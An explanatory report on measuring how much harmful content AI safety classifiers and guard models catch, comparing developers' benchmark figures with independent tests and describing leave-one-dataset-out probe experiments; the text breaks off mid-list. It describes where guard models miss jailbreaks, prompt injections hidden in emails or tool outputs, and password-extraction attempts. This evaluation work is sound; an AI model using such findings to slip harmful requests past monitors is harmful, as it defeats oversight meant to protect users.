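# How much harmful content safety classifiers catch: measured recall against estimated detection rates

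## What recall measures and what an estimated detection rate is

A content safety classifier is a program that labels text, images or conversations as harmful or allowed under a written policy. Social platforms use classifiers to check posts, and AI companies use them to check users' messages to a model and the model's replies. Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags. People who build, buy or regulate classifiers want to know recall in daily use, but they often can't measure it because that requires finding the harmful items the classifier missed. Instead, they rely on a test score, a company's statement or an expert's guess. Whether these substitutes come close to measured recall is an empirical question, but asking it clearly requires a few definitions.

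### Two settings

Suppose someone uploads a photograph to Instagram, where Meta forbids pornography but not all nudity, as Davy notes in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. A classifier scores the picture, and a high score can lead to removal or human review. Hash matching instead compares a digital fingerprint of the upload with fingerprints of known illegal files, so it finds only near-copies of those files. Detecting new material requires a classifier. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, recommends in its *Statement* (2026) that certain services use technology able to detect previously unidentified child abuse images.

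Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. A guard model, a content safety classifier built on a language model, labels the request safe or unsafe before the chatbot answers. It can also label the chatbot's answer before the user sees it.

### The four outcomes

Every decision ends in one of four ways. A flag on a harmful item is a hit, and a harmful item that passes is a miss. A flag on a harmless item is a false alarm, and a harmless item that passes is a correct pass. Statisticians call these true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. The glossary in Ofcom's *Legal framework, impact assessment and glossary* builds the standard measures from these counts:

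- recall = hits / (hits + misses)
- precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)
- false positive rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. The two are easy to confuse, but a classifier can have a very low false positive rate and still have very poor precision.

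Reviewers can measure a classifier's precision by checking everything it flags, but to count its misses they have to read what it let pass. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small Polish-language classifiers. One version, run on 3,000 random prompts that Polish users had sent to language models, flagged 85 of them (2.83%). Annotators judged 66 of those flags correct, a precision of 77.65%. They read only prompts that at least one of the compared classifiers had flagged, so the number of harmful prompts that all the classifiers missed is unknown, and the paper gives no recall for this traffic.

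Its figures do imply an upper limit on recall. An earlier version of the same classifier found 74 harmful prompts in the same sample under the same policy, so the newer version missed at least eight. The newer version's recall on that sample is therefore at most 89%, and it could be far lower.

### Why recall needs a false positive rate beside it

Most classifiers produce a score and flag content when that score exceeds a chosen threshold. This threshold, called the operating point, determines both recall and the false positive rate. Lowering it catches more harmful content but also raises more false alarms. A program that flags everything has 100% recall but is useless because it doesn't separate harmful content from harmless content. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says, "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives."

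A guard model's recall can vary widely with its threshold, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate at that threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports the recall of one unmodified guard model on 105 requests at several thresholds. The guard caught none of the requests when the threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and 68% of them when it wrongly flagged 10%.

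Developers trade recall against false positives when they tune a product. Wróbel and colleagues report that they changed only the threshold calibration for crime-related content between two versions of their smaller classifier. The false positive rate on real prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, and recall on a separate set of toxic prompts fell from 70.2% to 55.7%. They chose the second version because false alarms annoy users and may lead them to switch the filter off.

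The threshold is sometimes set implicitly, by how an evaluator counts a model's labels. Qwen Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, has three labels: safe, unsafe and controversial. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guard models and counted "controversial" as unsafe, which gave Qwen Guard a recall of 84.0% and first place. Counting "controversial" as safe would have lowered its recall to 46.8% and moved it to tenth place, but raised its precision from 68.8% to 89.1%.

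A rule that turns scores into actions has the same effect. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. On English messages about gambling harm, the service gave every harmful case a higher risk score than every harmless one, but still recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful cases. A lower cut-off would have caught every harmful case in that test with no false alarms.

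### Prevalence and the trouble with F1

Prevalence is the share of items in a stream that are harmful. For example, a classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate might screen 100,000 items from each of two streams.

| | Half the items are harmful | One item in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 50,000 | 100 |
| Hits | 45,000 | 90 |
| Misses | 5,000 | 10 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,998 |
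| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 97.8% | 4.3% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.08 |

Recall stays at 90% because it looks only at the harmful items. Precision collapses because 2% of a very large harmless crowd outnumbers 90% of a tiny harmful one. The general formula, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies to detectors of AI-generated images, is

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate).

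In the second stream, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for even half of its flags to be right.

The content a classifier looks for may be even rarer than the one in 1,000 assumed in the table's right-hand column. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, though it cautions that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change materially. Test sets have a much higher prevalence. In the benchmark that Harsh and colleagues assembled, 54.7% of the samples are unsafe.

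F1 has the same problem because it is calculated partly from precision. Tuzhykov measured F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.96 for bullying, social engineering and the recruitment of money mules (people who move stolen money through their own accounts), on English test sets split about evenly between harmful and harmless cases. If 1% of content were harmful, the same hit and false alarm rates would make only 18 to 36% of flags correct. He wrote the harmless cases to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms. The vendor engaged ImproveIT Solutions to commission and pay for the study, though Tuzhykov states that the vendor had no editorial control.

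A high F1 on a test set full of harmful prompts may not show that a classifier can tell them from safe ones. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, used a Polish benchmark in which 97% of the prompts concern crime. A program that gives every input the single label "crime" scores 0.910 there on micro F1, which pools the counts from all categories. When they set their own classifier's thresholds on that benchmark, the classifier flagged every safe input as crime.

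On the 14-model benchmark of Harsh and colleagues, flagging everything would score an F1 of about 0.71, and eight of the 14 guard models scored lower. F1 can also fall while recall rises. Many of the benchmark's labels come from a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and Harsh and colleagues varied the score at which a text counts as unsafe. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the unsafe share from 90.6% to 24.5%. Qwen Guard's answers stayed the same, but its recall rose from 0.71 to 0.92, because the remaining unsafe texts were the blatant ones, while its F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.49.

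An F1 score from a balanced test set does not carry over to real traffic. Recall and the false positive rate can in principle, because their formulas do not include prevalence, but only if the harmful and harmless items in real traffic resemble those in the test set. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends that evaluators state the prevalence they assume and report precision across a plausible range, which seems to be the minimum readers need.

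### Kinds of estimated detection rate

An estimated detection rate is a figure for a classifier's recall in deployment that someone states, forecasts or carries over from another setting, without measuring recall in that deployment.

An estimated detection rate is often a developer's test score that readers, and sometimes the developer, treat as a forecast for real use. Wróbel and colleagues have no recall figure for real prompts, so they offer their benchmark results as "indirect evidence of reasonable detection coverage". It is not obvious which result to apply to real use. A variant of their smaller classifier, trained on a third of the training pool, had a recall of 81% on texts from that pool, while the release version had a recall of 56% on the set of toxic prompts. Test scores can also be too pessimistic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that its tests of the model's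 replies use deliberately hard cases and that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

Most of the figures that platforms themselves publish are counts. Meta reported 66.6 million actions against adult nudity and sexual content in one quarter of late 2024, roughly double the number in the previous quarter. As Davy explains, the rise could mean that users posted more forbidden material, that the system caught more of it, or that it blocked more innocent posts. The count is not enough to tell which, because measuring recall requires people to judge what the system left up. The proactive rate, the share of removed items that a platform found before any user reported them, also leaves out harmful content that nobody found.

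A vendor or an official may simply claim that a tool works, and the claim may be true of something other than the tool in use. Tuzhykov notes that the published documentation for Tuteliq Detect describes a different version from the one customers use, and that the vendor says no third party has evaluated its figures. Official approval does not necessarily involve a new measurement. Ofcom, advising the British government on accuracy standards for tools that detect terrorism and child abuse content, asks for evidence of comprehensive testing, including the false positive rate. It does not recommend independent performance testing, partly to avoid cost. An accredited tool would have passed a useful audit of its developer's testing, but the recall figure would still come from the developer.

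Experts also forecast detection rates. A forecaster might predict that a particular guard model will catch 80% of jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse) in a test next year. Such a forecast can be checked only if it specifies the jailbreaks and the allowed false positive rate.

### What must match before a comparison

An estimate and a measurement can differ without either being mistaken, if they describe different quantities. Five things have to match.

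The unit counted is the easiest detail to overlook, and it affects both prevalence and recall. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. OpenAI has also observed that signs of risk may be spread over many messages. A classifier that checks each message separately can miss signs that appear only across the conversation. Platforms may also count views instead of posts. Suppose a classifier removes nine of ten harmful posts before anyone sees them, but the tenth gets as many views as the other nine would have gotten together. The classifier's recall is then 90% by post but 50% by view.

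The definition of harm has to be the same too. Tuzhykov counted three kinds of message as harmful: those from perpetrators, those from victims describing ongoing harm, and third-party reports of ongoing harm. Across all languages, Tuteliq Detect caught 91% of them. Under a policy that counts only the perpetrators' messages, recall in the same run is 95%. Recall on the third-party reports was 64%, which lowered the overall figure, although he sent them without the optional settings that the service offers for such reports.

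Recall can also vary with the population of messages the classifier reads, including who wrote them and in what style and language. Language models wrote all of Tuzhykov's test cases. Recall was 93.6% on the cases written by Claude and 67.9% on a separate control set written by Qwen. The control set had only 28 harmful cases, so the second figure is rough. The study did not test messages from real people.

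Recall depends on the classifier's threshold, so two recall figures are comparable only at the same operating point. In practice, this means comparing recall at the same false positive rate, measured on similar harmless text. The same threshold gives different false positive rates on everyday chat and on trick questions.

Finally, measured recall depends on the date of the test. The vendor of Tuteliq Detect put out new releases almost daily during the study. When Tuzhykov sent the same 443 cases to two successive releases, recall rose from 90.0% to 97.3% and the false positive rate from 2.2% to 3.1%. Both releases used the same underlying model, and he attributes the change to the software layer around it. Results also varied within a single release. Across three runs, decisions differed on 3.2% of all cases and recall for one English category varied by up to 3.4 percentage points, so a gap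 of that size between an estimate and a measurement may be noise.

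## Developers' test results and independent tests of the same classifiers

Developers usually publish test scores when they release a guard model, and outside groups have tested many of the same models. The results can differ widely. The model card *Llama Guard 4 12B*, which Meta published alongside the model, lists a recall of 69% on harmful English answers. Harsh and colleagues measured a recall of 33% for the same model on their benchmark. Most of that gap seems to come from the choice of test items.

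### How developers build a test

A developer has to collect items, label them, keep the test items out of training and choose a threshold.

The items are often partly synthetic. For IBM's first Granite Guardian models, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues took the opening messages from a public set of conversations, had three language models answer them, and sent 7,000 message-answer pairs to human annotators (*Granite Guardian*, 2024). They then added synthetic data, including harmful requests that a language model had rewritten as jailbreaks. For Qwen3Guard, the Qwen Team at Alibaba collected over 1.19 million samples, according to its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The team generated harmful and harmless prompts in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Models with safety training rarely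 write harmful answers, so the team got those from models without it.

Labels come from people, other models or both. Padhi and colleagues had three people label every pair independently. The annotators' agreement on prompts was 0.894 for unethical behaviour but only 0.725 for jailbreaking. The Qwen Team had several Qwen models vote on unlabelled samples. The voted labels scored an F1 above 0.9 against a human-labelled set, so some differed from the human labels. The team later used a larger Qwen model to correct some of the errors.

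The simplest way to get test items is to set aside part of the training pool, but this tends to raise the classifier's score because the test text shares the sources and style of the training data. Padhi and colleagues and the Qwen Team mostly tested on public datasets that other groups had built. Padhi and colleagues used eight of them for harmful content and favoured ones unlike their training data. They counted an item as harmful if it was labelled unsafe in its dataset, so what counted as a miss depended on each dataset's policy.

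Padhi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for their main recall figures. They also calculated recall at fixed false positive rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, which is more useful to a buyer who must limit false alarms. The choice of thresholds can bias a comparison between models. *PGuard* (2026) set its new guard model's thresholds on held-out data but ran most competing models at their default settings. The tuning alone may have improved the new model's results.

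Training data can also shift the operating point. When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples in training, the model classified some borderline items as safe that it had previously classified as unsafe.

### What the developers report

Meta reports that, on English text, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful answers (its recall) and flagged 11% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). Across seven other languages, recall was 43% and the false positive rate was 3%. Recall was 41% on conversations with one image and 61% on those with several.

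All of these figures are for classifying a model's answers, not users' requests. Meta says only that the test set is in-house. For English, it averages the results so that each of 13 categories of harm counts equally, however common it is in use. Meta gives no figures for competing models because they typically follow different policies, which in its view makes a direct comparison impossible.

The Qwen Team's tables of safety results contain only F1 scores, and recall appears only in a chart covering four datasets. The largest version of Qwen3Guard has an average F1 of 90.0 across seven sets of English prompts. According to a note under the table, the team counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode) for each dataset, whichever gave the higher score. Using one mode throughout gives an average of 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose). A competing model, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B,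 averaged 87.0 in the same tests, so picking the mode for each dataset moved Qwen3Guard from second place to first.

The team has a reasonable argument for doing this, because the datasets use different standards for what is harmful. On ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a public chatbot, the loose mode scored 82.8 and the strict mode 68.9. On Aegis, the strict mode scored 91.4 and the loose mode 76.0. A customer with a clear policy could choose the mode that fits it, but a customer who doesn't know which dataset resembles their traffic can't expect a score of 90.0.

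A test based on a developer's own policy can also favour that developer's model. The Qwen Team tested several guard models on an in-house set of Chinese prompts about politically sensitive topics. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored an F1 of 88.6 in strict mode, and Llama Guard 4 scored 18.9. Meta's policy covers false information about voting but has no general category for sensitive political topics, so the test measured Llama Guard 4 on a task Meta had not designed it for.

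OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives no recall for content classification either. These two guard models read a policy supplied by the user and reason about whether a text breaks it. The smaller model scored an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, and 79.9% on ToxicChat. In a harder in-house test, OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model classified the text correctly under all of them. The smaller model was correct on 43.6% of texts and the larger one on 46.3%. Recall can't be calculated from those percentages because a false alarm under any one policy makes the answer incorrect, just as a miss does.

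OpenAI ran the same tests on Safety Reasoner, a model it uses internally for moderation. Safety Reasoner got 52.2% of texts right in the multi-policy test and had F1 scores of 82.8% and 81.3% on the two public datasets. Models of this kind are slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner assesses.

When a second classifier checks only the items that a first one flags, the system misses any harmful content the first one misses. If each classifier catches 90% of the harmful items it receives, the system catches 81%. A developer's score for the second classifier alone would therefore overestimate the system's recall.

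Padhi and colleagues lead with AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Granite Guardian's AUC on harmful content is 0.871, so it scores the harmful item higher in about 87% of such pairs. AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds, so models with the same AUC can have quite different recall at the threshold a customer uses.

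### Independent tests

Harsh and colleagues at the AI company Domyn ran 14 open guard models on 79,331 items from four public datasets. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 84.0% of the harmful items, followed by Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard at 77.3% and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, at 73.8%. Llama Guard 4 caught 33.3% and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model 24.9%. Model size did not predict recall. Harsh and colleagues conclude that high precision can't make up for low recall, and they call the more conservative models dangerous.

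Their ranking changes when false alarms are counted. The paper's recall and precision figures imply that Qwen3Guard flagged 46% of the safe items, Llama Guard 4 flagged 11% and gpt-oss-safeguard 7%. (A chart in the paper implies higher rates for the last two, but the published recall, precision and accuracy are consistent with one another.) PoliteGuard, a small program that classifies text by politeness, came ninth with a recall of 59%, well above Llama Guard 4. But it also flagged 54% of the safe items, so it barely distinguished harmful items from safe ones.

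Averages over so many items can also hide a failure on a single dataset. Qwen3Guard caught only 55% of the 154 requests from StrongREJECT, a set of prompts that AI models ought to refuse, while five other guard models caught all of them. Harsh and colleagues suspect a bias specific to that dataset.

GuardBench draws on a wider range of data. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built it from 40 datasets, five of them new, and included tests in French, German, Italian and Spanish. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on the first public leaderboard. The best four scored 85% or 86%, and models from Nvidia and Meta scored between 76% and 82%. IBM Research doesn't say what these percentages measure, and it has an interest in the ranking.

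The leaderboard is still a useful check, since a third party ran it and some of the datasets were new to IBM's developers. It is a weaker check on how the models handle unfamiliar text, because 35 of the 40 datasets already existed and a developer could have trained on some of them. The datasets also don't share a definition of harm. As Harsh and colleagues note, GuardBench's creators acknowledged that no generally accepted taxonomy of unsafe content exists. *GuardSet-X* (2025) similarly criticizes many benchmarks for relying on ad hoc lists of risks instead of standard safety policies.

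*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers newer guard models, including Granite Guardian 4.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, worked on it in partnership with Nvidia, which has a stake in the outcome because it develops guard models itself. Artificial Analysis states that it conducted the analysis independently.

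Artificial Analysis tested the models on 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous. It ranks the models by their average F1 across the three datasets, weighted equally, so the 450 handwritten XSTest prompts count as much as the 5,083 ToxicChat prompts from real users. It also charts recall against the share of safe prompts that each model lets through.

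About 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are toxic, which is much closer to real traffic than the 55% in the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues. But that leaves only about 360 toxic prompts for measuring recall, so a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

Independent tests can still use items that a classifier's developer already knows. The Qwen Team had already reported results on all three datasets, and OpenAI had done so on ToxicChat. The Allen Institute for AI made both WildGuardTest and WildGuard, one of the models compared.

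Artificial Analysis also had to write a policy for the models that need one. Its policy for gpt-oss-safeguard gives a request for a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as an example of safe content. The Qwen Team's policy lists any sexual imagery or references as a category of harm, so a classifier that follows one policy perfectly will make mistakes when judged by the other.

BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, separates plain harmful questions from similar questions inside jailbreaks. It has 990 plain prompts (a third each harmless, borderline and harmful) and over 5,000 jailbreak versions. The harmful material falls into 11 categories. CeSIA tested specialised products, including LLM Guard, Prompt Guard and Nvidia's NeMo, mostly in January and February 2025. None detected more than 80% in every category. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plain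 questions in some of the most dangerous categories, such as hacking and weapons of mass destruction.

CeSIA asked general language models such as GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, and they beat the specialised products on an overall score. Half of that score is based on avoiding false alarms on plain harmless prompts, and the other half is split between detecting plain harmful prompts and detecting harmful jailbreaks. In a follow-up on 100 prompts, a vote among three general models detected 94% of the harmful ones, compared with 90% for the best single model.

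This result partly reflects the purpose of LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which specialise in detecting jailbreaks and similar attacks. A plain question about making a bomb contains no jailbreak. CeSIA replies that a filter in real use is exposed to every kind of misuse. That is a good reason not to rely on such a product alone, but it doesn't contradict a developer's claim about jailbreak detection.

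Some of the products also flagged everything inside a familiar jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, because they were responding to the template rather than to harmful content. The BELLS score doesn't penalise this, because it leaves out harmless requests in jailbreak templates. The omission arguably matters little, since ordinary users have no reason to put a recipe request in a jailbreak.

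There are only 30 plain harmful prompts per category on average, so the detection rates for single categories are rough. The results date from early 2025 and don't cover AI companies' private filters. For instance, CeSIA could not test Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers because they aren't publicly available.

### What the labels in a benchmark measure

In the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues, 31,583 of the 43,393 harmful items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of snippets of web text. A text counted as unsafe if its highest toxicity score from Perspective, a classifier developed at Google, was above 0.5. Recall on these items is therefore the share of texts scored as toxic by Perspective that a guard model also flags. If Perspective wrongly scores a harmless text as toxic and the guard model doesn't flag it, the benchmark counts this as a miss.

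The scores average the toxicity of the prompt and of the text that followed it on the web. The study evaluates only prompts, so some labels may depend on words that the guard models were not given.

About 56% of the RealToxicityPrompts texts are also close calls, scoring between 0.4 and 0.6, within 0.1 of the cut-off. All of the benchmark's safe items come from this source, and nearly four-fifths of them score above 0.3, so Qwen3Guard's false positive rate of 46% was measured on text that is often mildly toxic. The rate may be much lower on everyday requests, which this benchmark doesn't include.

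The ranking of two classifiers can reverse from one dataset to another. Llama Guard 4 caught 22% of the harmful items from RealToxicityPrompts but 92% of the requests from HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful content or help. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, caught 71% and 7% respectively. The results differ because Llama Guard 4 mainly detects dangerous requests, while EthicalEye mainly detects offensive language.

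The other three datasets in this benchmark supply only harmful items. They say nothing about false alarms. Precision on such a set is 100% for any classifier that flags anything at all, since every flag is right. F1 then depends only on recall:

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall), so recall = F1 / (2 − F1).

F1 makes weak results on the HarmBench prompts look better. The Qwen Team measured an F1 of 57.3, which corresponds to a recall of only 40%, for the largest version of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model.

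Wrong labels distort measured recall even in a carefully chosen dataset. Suppose a test set has 1,000 items labelled harmful, but 100 of them are actually harmless. A classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate flags 810 of the 900 harmful items and 2 of the 100 harmless ones. Its measured recall is 812 out of 1,000, or about 81%, and a perfect classifier's would be 90%.

Label errors can also make recall look too high. If the labeller misses a harmful item, that item is left out of the recall calculation, so a classifier that also misses it isn't penalised. Suppose a pool of text contains 1,000 harmful items and a labelling model flags 800 of them. A classifier trained on that model's labels might catch 760 of those 800 but only 20 of the other 200. Its true recall would be 78%, but a test using the same model's labels would show 95%. The risk is greater when the labeller and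 the classifier come from the same family of models, as with Qwen3Guard's training labels, although its developers used other people's labels for most of their tests.

### Comparing the two sets of figures

The table compares figures from developers' documents with the results of Harsh and colleagues. The false positive rates in the third column are calculated from their published recall and precision.

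| Classifier | Developer's figure | Independent figure | Same test set? | Same threshold? | Same definition of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Recall 69%, false positive rate 11% | Recall 33%, false positive rate 11% | No: in-house answers, public prompts | Probably: the model's own safe or unsafe label | No |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Average F1 89% on English prompts | F1 76%, recall 84%, false positive rate 46% | No, apart from HarmBench | No: better mode per dataset, strict mode throughout | No |
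| Granite Guardian | AUC 0.871 (first version) | Recall 69%, false positive rate 25% (version 3.3) | No: different mixes of data | No: AUC covers all thresholds | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | F1 83% and 80% on two datasets | F1 38%, recall 25%, false positive rate 7% | No | Probably: the model's own label | No: different written policies |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, HarmBench only | Recall 100% (from F1) | Recall 100% | Largely | Yes: strict mode | Largely |

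None of the first four pairs matches on all three counts, so a lower independent figure does not prove that the developer overstated its results.

Llama Guard 4's recall was 69% in Meta's test and 33% in the independent benchmark. The false positive rates were equal, but the recall figures are not directly comparable because the tests used different harmful and harmless items. On BeaverTails, the only dataset in the benchmark with human annotations, Llama Guard 4 caught 63%, fairly close to Meta's figure. Almost all of the shortfall came from the toxic web text in RealToxicityPrompts. If Llama Guard 4 had caught 69% there too, its overall recall would have been about 68%.

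Llama Guard 4 catches most violent content but few threats, insults or swear words. Meta's policy seems to explain this better than a reliance on keywords, which Harsh and colleagues suggest. Swear words are the easiest thing to find by keyword, yet Llama Guard 4 caught only 12% of the profanity. The policy has no category for profanity or ordinary insults, but it does cover threats and hate based on characteristics such as race or religion, so it is harder to explain the 21% recall on threats this way.

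A classifier can also score higher in an independent test than in its developer's own. The Qwen Team, a competitor, measured an average F1 of 67.5 for Llama Guard 4 on models' answers, higher than the 61% that Meta reports for English. F1 rises with the share of harmful items in a test, so the higher score does not necessarily mean that Meta understated its model's performance.

The two AUC figures for Granite Guardian, 0.871 from IBM and 0.718 from Harsh and colleagues, are not directly comparable. The lower figure equals the average of the model's recall (69%) and the share of safe items it let through (75%), which is the result an AUC calculation gives when it uses yes-or-no labels instead of scores. It describes performance at a single operating point, while IBM's figure covers all of them. The two tests also used different versions of the model.

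The gap for gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to explain. It caught only 20% of the harmful items from RealToxicityPrompts, and even on BeaverTails, which people had annotated, it caught only 36%. The policies may be responsible, since Harsh and colleagues wrote a policy prompt for each category while OpenAI used its own. Or the model may have a high threshold for flagging content. Running it on the same items with both sets of policies would help show which explanation is right.

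The closest match between developers' tests and independent ones is on HarmBench. The Qwen Team reports an F1 of 100.0 there for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which means it caught every harmful request. Harsh and colleagues kept 103 HarmBench requests, and Qwen3Guard caught all of those too. For Llama Guard 4, the Qwen Team's F1 of 97.2 corresponds to a recall of about 95%, and Harsh and colleagues found 92%. Two separate teams therefore get nearly the same recall when the requests are plainly harmful and come from the same source. But HarmBench has been public since 2024, and developers may have trained their classifiers on its requests or similar ones.

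## Experiments with datasets the classifier has never seen

Outside testers rarely know which public prompts a developer used in training. Researchers who train their own classifier can leave a whole source of data out of training and then measure recall on it. Recall is usually lower on the excluded source, but the drop ranges from one percentage point to nearly all of the classifier's recall.

### Why a random split overstates recall

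Researchers often pool several datasets, shuffle the items and set some aside for testing. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the pool into five parts and test on each part in turn after training on the other four. The classifier is never tested on items it was trained on, but its training data does include other items from the same datasets.

Testing a classifier on datasets it has never seen matters because items in the same dataset can share features that come from how the dataset was made. The benchmark in Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) includes Mosscap, a collection of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. Every Mosscap item in the benchmark starts with the same hidden instructions to the chatbot, including the password. A classifier could learn to recognise those instructions and catch every Mosscap item in a random test split without learning anything about attempts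 to steal passwords. It would then miss similar attempts on a chatbot with different instructions.

A dataset shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand for reasons unrelated to harm. Shortcuts are easiest to learn when a dataset is entirely harmful or entirely harmless, because a classifier can then get the label right just by recognising the dataset. Eleven of the datasets in Fomin's benchmark are like this, including a set of harmless emails from the energy company Enron.

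### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin pooled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 items, 47% of them malicious. The malicious items include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden information, and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model. An injection is indirect if the attacker hides it in material that the model processes, such as an email.

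His main classifiers are probes, which read a language model's internal activations instead of the text. He ran each prompt through a language model, recorded the activations at the end of the user's message, and fitted a logistic regression to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. He did this for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and two small Qwen 3.5 models.

In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the researcher sets one dataset aside, trains a new classifier on all the others and tests it on the one set aside. The researcher then repeats this for every dataset. Fomin merged one tiny dataset into Mosscap because the two share the same hidden instructions, which left 17 rounds. The score for dataset i is

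score(i) = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where Dᵢ is the dataset left out, f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on the rest, and M is the chosen measure, such as accuracy or recall.

With Llama, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. The probe therefore scored the benign item above the malicious one in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4%. AUC fell by 8.0 points with Gemma, 15.4 with the larger Qwen model and 16.5 with the smaller one. All four probes had scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, so those scores did not indicate that the Qwen probes would do so much worse on new data.

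Recall itself can be read from the datasets that contain only malicious items, because accuracy on them is the same thing as recall. The Llama probe, at its default threshold of 0.5, had never seen the dataset in question:

| Dataset left out | Content | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections hidden in the output of software tools | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% |
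| LLMail | Injections hidden in emails | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8% |

Recall was 99.5% on Mosscap's official test split, with other Mosscap items in training. The two Mosscap figures come from different samples of the dataset, so the choice of items could explain some of the 20-point difference. On new sources, recall fell and false alarms rose. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails when it had trained on similar emails, and 17.4% when it had not.

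AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet recall on them differs by 48 points. The 90.8% for AdvBench probably overstates recall on a new kind of harm, since HarmBench was still in the training pool. When Fomin left out both datasets, average recall on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The 42.8% for HarmBench may understate the recall of guard models in general, because without HarmBench, AdvBench's 520 items were the only dataset of plain harmful requests left in a pool of over 100,000. Guard models built for such requests catch over 90% of HarmBench, although it may have been in their training data.

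Small design choices also changed the results. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, but its counterpart on the smaller Qwen model caught none of it. Reading Llama's activations four tokens later raised recall on HarmBench to 65.0% but cut it to 29.1% on LLMail. A developer would need labelled examples of the new data to know which setting to choose.

The best threshold for F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset, so a lower threshold could have recovered some of the lost recall, but with more false alarms. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation called Gate AI, which fixes one threshold at a low false positive rate and then checks whether it still works on datasets left out of training. This is closer to a customer's situation, because a customer has to set a threshold before seeing the attacks.

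### Evidence that classifiers learn shortcuts

Fomin trained another classifier to guess which dataset an item came from. Using the same activations as his main probe, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. So the activations contain plenty of information about an item's origin, but this doesn't prove that the harm probe uses it.

To look for shortcuts inside a classifier, he used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large number of features, few of them active at once. Each feature ideally stands for one concept. He then trained a harm classifier on these features and checked how well each feature's weight survived when he left out a dataset:

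retention of feature j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets).

A retention near 1 means that the classifier relies on the feature regardless of which datasets it is trained on. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. On Llama, the share of shortcuts falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

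Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

He also tried seven remedies, none of which came close to closing it:

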